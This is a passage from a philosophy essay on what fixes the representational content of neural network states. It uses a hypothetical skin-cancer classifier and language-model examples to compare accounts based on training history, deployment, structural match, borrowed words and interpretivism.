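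The paper's own argument is based on what researchers try to explain. Researchers who study the internal workings of AI models want to predict failures and build models that serve people better, so they ask how a component contributes to the tasks people now use the model for. The paper argues that this role may differ from the one training stabilised. This description of the research seems only partly right. Suppose a network fails at a clinic that does not put rulers beside worrying lesions. The clinic's purpose makes this a failure, but researchers also want to know why it happened, which is that rulers went with malignant labels in training.

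Purposes also don't fully settle what states inside the network represent. M helps to find cancers by carrying information about malignancy and also about ragged borders. The Roman minerals similarly contributed by forming plates, stopping cracks and keeping harbour walls standing. To choose one of these descriptions, the deployment account needs something like Shea's preference for correlations that explain success directly.

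Damage creates a further problem for the deployment account. On a historical account, the copy that responds to freckles because of a transmission error is defective. On the deployment account, it is unclear what function M is failing to perform in that copy, because M has never helped find cancers there. A defender could appeal to what M does in other copies, but that would rely on the copy's origin.

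### Matching structure

Some philosophers think internal states can represent the world as a road map does, through relations among the states that match relations in the world. The standard example is the rat's hippocampus, which contains cells that each become active in a particular place. Cells for neighbouring places are strongly connected, and the rat seems to use this pattern to plan routes. In *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, Williams (2025) examines whether the same kind of match could give language models content about the world.

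In 2021, Abdou and colleagues compared the activity that colour words produce in three language models with the arrangement of those colours in a colour space based on human perception. Words for similar colours tended to produce similar activity, and the match was modest but statistically significant. Gurnee and Tegmark found directions in the activity of other models along which historical events are ordered by date.

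A match by itself proves little, because matches are so easy to find. Take eight units with different levels of activity and any eight cities. Pair the least active unit with the most westerly city, the next with the next, and so on, and the units' activity will mirror the order of the cities from west to east. Researchers who study language models don't have this much freedom, since the model's response to a city's name fixes the pairing. But their matches can still be accidents or by-products, and so Williams requires that the system use the match. This involves two conditions:

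- **Causal sensitivity:** later processing must respond to the relations between the internal states. Neurons might differ slightly in hue, and their hues might mirror something in the world, but nothing in the brain responds to hue.
- **Success relevance:** the system's success must depend on how closely the internal relations match the external ones. Distances in a frog's neural activity might happen to match distances between asteroids in another galaxy, but this would not help explain how the frog gets fed.

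There is some evidence of causal sensitivity. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick gave a language model the example of France and Paris and asked for the capital of Poland. Certain layers added a vector to the model's activity that changed the likely answer from "Poland" to "Warsaw". When the researchers added the same vector while the model was processing "China", the answer tended to become "Beijing". The method had no effect in 37 per cent of cases, but where it worked, the model seemed to use one relation for many countries.

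Success relevance is harder to establish, because the words "Poland" and "Warsaw" are related in text much as the country and the city are related in the world. A model might use the match with word patterns, and the match with geography would then be a side effect. Williams suggests altering a model's activity so that it matches either the geography or the word patterns more closely, and seeing which change helps more. The experiment needs cases where geography and word patterns differ. For example, "Australia" may appear with "Sydney" more often than with "Canberra".

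Chen, Gan and colleagues ran part of this experiment in 2023. They shifted two models' activity for a city's name away from the activity that fitted its true latitude and longitude, and the models became much worse at naming the country the city is in. Shifting the activity the other way helped only a little. They did not test a change that weakened only the match with word patterns. Williams also objects that they scored the answers against geography, although both models had been trained only to predict text. On this view, the right measure of success for such models is how probable the answer is.

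This objection shows the main weakness of structure as a rival to training. Success relevance is defined relative to a task, and Williams, following Shea, takes the task from the model's training history. A structural match can therefore help determine what a state is about, but only after something else has determined what counts as success.

Lee and Calder (2023), in *The many problems with S-representation (and how to solve them)*, offer conditions that might seem to avoid this dependence. An internal structure must correspond to something relevant to the system's task, guide the system's behaviour through this correspondence and be usable when that thing is absent, and the system must be able to detect a mismatch. A rat can correct its map when a route fails, so the standard seems to lie within the rat. But the hospital's network gets no feedback when a mole turns out to be benign, and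 even during training, a program outside the network compared its outputs with the labels. M therefore fails the last condition, although Lee and Calder allow that there may be other ways to represent.

### Borrowed words

People can think about things they barely understand. Someone who suspects that their arthritis has spread to their thigh is mistaken, because arthritis affects only joints, but they are still thinking about arthritis. Social externalists explain this by saying that the content of a person's concept depends partly on what the associated word means in their community, and especially on how experts use it.

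Butlin extends this to chatbots. A medical chatbot that has never had a headache could share our concept of a headache if it has the function of diagnosing patients and is disposed to follow people's use of the word. In his example, a chatbot applies the word "tattoo" to a mark that a user made with a marker pen, then changes its usage when the user corrects it. He doesn't extend the argument to models that only predict text, because he thinks they lack representations of such things.

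In *Babbling Stochastic Parrots?*, Koch assumes that language models have no mental states but argues that their words still refer. The argument relies on Saul Kripke's account of names, in which someone gives a person the name "Aristotle" and others pick it up and pass it on, so that a speaker today can refer to Aristotle while knowing almost nothing about him. According to Koch, training on human text can preserve this chain, both for names and for words that get their reference from samples, such as "gold". A random letter generator that happened to print "Kripke was a philosopher" would be outside the chain, so its output would not be about Kripke. Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever had already defended an externalist approach to the content of AI systems, though without discussing language models in particular.

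If Koch is right, a chatbot that tells a user with ink on the calf "You have a rash" produces a false sentence, because "rash" refers to rashes however the model was trained. This is a simple and plausible standard for outputs, but it may not apply to S, the state that becomes active when a text mentions a rash, because S is not a word. A printing press can print a false sentence about a rash without any part of the press being about rashes. Koch's argument does not settle whether S is about rashes, as a thought can be, or is more like a piece of type.

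Butlin's argument applies to internal states only in systems that have the relevant concepts and accept correction. The hospital's network does neither, at least once the engineers have frozen its weights. It outputs a number, and the hospital's staff attach the word "malignant" to it. When they do this for a keratosis, they misdescribe the patient's skin, but M need not mean what the word means.

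### Interpreters, glosses and denial

Another approach starts with the person trying to make sense of the system. Chalmers traces it to a problem David Lewis posed in 1974. Lewis asked how we could work out what a man called Karl believes and wants, and what his words mean, if we knew every physical fact about him. Donald Davidson had set a harder version, in which the interpreter has only Karl's behaviour. In Chalmers's version for AI, the interpreter knows the network's weights, activity, inputs, outputs and history, along with relevant facts about its surroundings. Interpretivist theories hold, roughly, that a system's beliefs and goals are the ones the best interpretation would give it.

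This approach can apply to systems that have no minds. Chalmers suggests that even a thermostat plausibly represents the temperature as 60 degrees and has a goal of 70, in a broader sense of these terms than we apply to people. If interpreters use only present facts, they will interpret the hospital's network and its accidental double the same way.

A system's behaviour may not single out one interpretation. In 2022 Meng and colleagues edited a language model, GPT-J, so that it completed "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Rome". The edited model also advised people who wanted to see the tower to fly to Rome, as if its belief about the tower had changed. But Chalmers notes that it did not complete "Rome has a tower called" with "Eiffel Tower". An interpreter could credit the model with either a false belief about the tower or a narrower disposition that concerns sentences beginning with the tower's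 name, since each fits some of its behaviour.

Egan thinks that such choices depend on what we find useful. Flies, small dark moving things and nutritious flying objects all cause the same state in a frog, and each of these relations can help explain how the frog gets fed. Shea's condition selects nutritious objects because they give the most direct explanation. Egan accepts that all these relations are objective, but argues that preferring the most direct explanation reflects theorists' interests. On her view, calling a state a representation of flies is a "gloss", a convenient shorthand for some of its correlations with the world. A doctor might gloss M as "malignant" and an engineer as "ragged border", and on this view neither would have discovered M's real content.

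Shea replies that someone who accepts the same facts about correlation, function and success is only disagreeing about terminology. Egan answers that these facts explain the frog's successes and failures without mentioning content. Her view is hard to refute by experiment. Researchers can remove the rulers and see whether M still responds to lesions, but this shows only what M responds to, not which responses are errors. The drawback of her view is that no biopsy could reveal a mistake in M itself, only a mistake relative to the gloss the doctor has chosen.

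Daniel Hutto and Erik Myin take a more radical position, which Mann and Pain (2021) describe and criticise in *Teleosemantics and the hard problem of content*. Hutto and Myin accept that selection can give a state the job of tracking something, and that the state can fail at it. Mann and Pain illustrate tracking with car headlights that brighten when a sensor registers falling light. If the sensor gives the wrong signal, the road stays dark. But Hutto and Myin deny that failing to guide a response well is the same as being false. They think genuine content requires social practices. On this view, M can fail to do the job the hospital uses it for, but this failure does not amount to misrepresenting a mole.

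Mann and Pain separate the objection's demand that contentful states can be true or false from its demand that they represent things in a particular way, as when someone thinks of Venus as the morning star without realising that it is also the evening star. They reject the second demand because Millikan explains such confusions without supposing that a representation has to present its object in a particular way.

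They accept the first demand and argue that Millikan's theory meets it. A honeybee's dance guides other bees to food by corresponding to where the food is. The dancers and their audience evolved together, so the dance is *supposed* to correspond to the food's location in a particular way. If there is no food at the place it indicates, the dance is inaccurate. In Millikan's theory, therefore, the function itself determines what the correspondence should be, rather than being added to an ordinary correlation like the one between tree rings and age.

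This reply helps less with M than it seems to. Mann and Pain concede that the objection may threaten theories such as Dretske's, which combine having a function with carrying information, and the argument that training gives M a function followed Dretske. To use their reply, we would have to treat M as a signal between earlier and later layers. Training did adapt these layers to each other, as evolution adapted the dancers and their audience. But we would also have to say what the later layers use M to achieve, which is difficult for any one layer of a deep network.

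### Sorting photographs by camera

A change of use illustrates the disagreement. Suppose that all the hospital's training photographs came from one type of camera, so information about cameras could not have lowered the loss. Years later, an archivist has 1,000 photographs with no record of which camera took them. Phones took 840, and a magnifying camera that the clinic reserved for worrying lesions took the other 160. The archivist discovers that M is active for 130 of the magnified photographs and 16 of the phone photographs. Sorting by M therefore classifies 130 + 824 = 954 photographs correctly, and the archivist starts using the network for this without changing its weights.

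M becomes active for a phone picture of a cancer and for a magnified picture of a harmless mole. The theories give different verdicts:

| Source of M's accuracy condition | Phone picture of a cancer | Magnified picture of a harmless mole |
|---|---|---|
| Training, if it made M about malignancy | Accurate | Inaccurate |
| The designers' purpose of finding cancers | Accurate | Inaccurate |
| The archivist's purpose, if it makes M about cameras | Inaccurate | Accurate |
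| A structural match | No verdict without a task | No verdict without a task |
| The meaning of borrowed words | No verdict, as M is not a word | No verdict, as M is not a word |
| Egan's gloss | Depends on what we want to explain | Depends on what we want to explain |
| Hutto and Myin's denial | Neither | Neither |

If the archivist's purpose makes M about cameras, M's content changed when the archivist started work, although the network stayed the same. The clinic and the archivist might use the output of the same run, in which case a single occurrence of M would be accurate for the clinic and inaccurate for the archivist. This is consistent, but it makes content a relation between a state and a user, and there may be many users.

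The deployment account doesn't have to lead to this result. By its own definition, M's function depends on how M contributes to the sorting, and M contributes by picking out dangerous-looking lesions, which the clinic photographed with the magnifying camera. The Romans wanted durable concrete, but the function of their minerals was to form plates. Likewise, the archivist wants to identify cameras, but M's function can be to pick out dangerous-looking lesions. In that case, M was right about the phone picture, and the archivist was wrong to take M as a sign of the camera.

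Describing M in terms of dangerous-looking lesions seems better because the description still applies when circumstances change. If the clinic starts using the magnifying camera for every patient, M will go on responding to dangerous-looking lesions and the sorting will fail. But the definition also allows the other description, since M contributes to the sorting by correlating with the camera. Under either description, the archivist's purpose makes it an error for the system as a whole to put the phone picture in the wrong pile.

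Butlin's view leads to a stricter conclusion. He discounted people's later uses of GPT-3 because those uses did not shape it. By the same reasoning, the archivist's project adds no content to any part of the network.

### One model, three jobs

The archivist's network had one training task and one later use, but language models often go through several stages of training. Suppose engineers pretrain a model to predict text and then fine-tune it using ratings that favour true answers. Three organisations then use identical copies with frozen weights. A travel company uses its copy to answer customers' questions, a polling firm uses one to predict what most people would say, and a publisher uses one to continue a novel set in 1990.

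Williams imagines that Poland moves its capital from Warsaw to Kraków and hardly anyone hears about it for a while. The copies still answer "Warsaw" when asked for the capital.

| Stage or use | What counts as success | Is "Warsaw" a success? |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | The most probable next word | Yes |
| Fine-tuning | A true answer | No |
| Travel company | A true answer | No |
| Polling firm | The answer most people would give | Yes |
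| Publisher | An answer that fits a story set in 1990 | Yes |

Williams, like Coelho Mollo and Millière, argues that pretraining and fine-tuning set different tasks, because an answer's falsity helps explain how the weights change in fine-tuning but not in pretraining.

The later stage does not necessarily replace the earlier one. Suppose the raters never saw a question about capital cities. Fine-tuning might then have left the states behind "Warsaw" as they were, and only pretraining would explain why the model has them. Alternatively, fine-tuning might have made the model rely more heavily on whatever states it uses to track facts, including facts it was never asked about, and the states behind "Warsaw" could have acquired a new function along with the rest. Engineers could investigate which of these happened in a particular model by comparing its weights and the effects of interventions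 before and after fine-tuning.

The three organisations cannot all determine what these states are about in the same way, but they may not need to. Let C be an internal state, used by all three copies, that links Poland with Warsaw. Williams suggests that a model imitating someone with poor geography might start from a representation of the real capital and then shift its answer away from the truth. The polling firm's copy could likewise start from the real capital and then adjust for what people are likely to say. C would then be about which city is the capital, and after the capital moved it would be inaccurate in all three copies, even though "Warsaw" is the right output for the polling firm. If C only tracks which words go together, it is accurate in all three copies, even though the travel company has misinformed a customer.

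Most plausibly, then, the current use sets the standard for the output, while the stages of training that built an internal state or kept it in place set the standard for that state. This division can change over time, because use can become part of training. If engineers retrain the travel company's copy on customer complaints, the capital's move will start to affect its weights. The polling firm might retrain its copy on survey answers, which would keep favouring "Warsaw" until the news spread. The same question could eventually produce states with different accuracy conditions in the two copies, but by then their weights would differ too.
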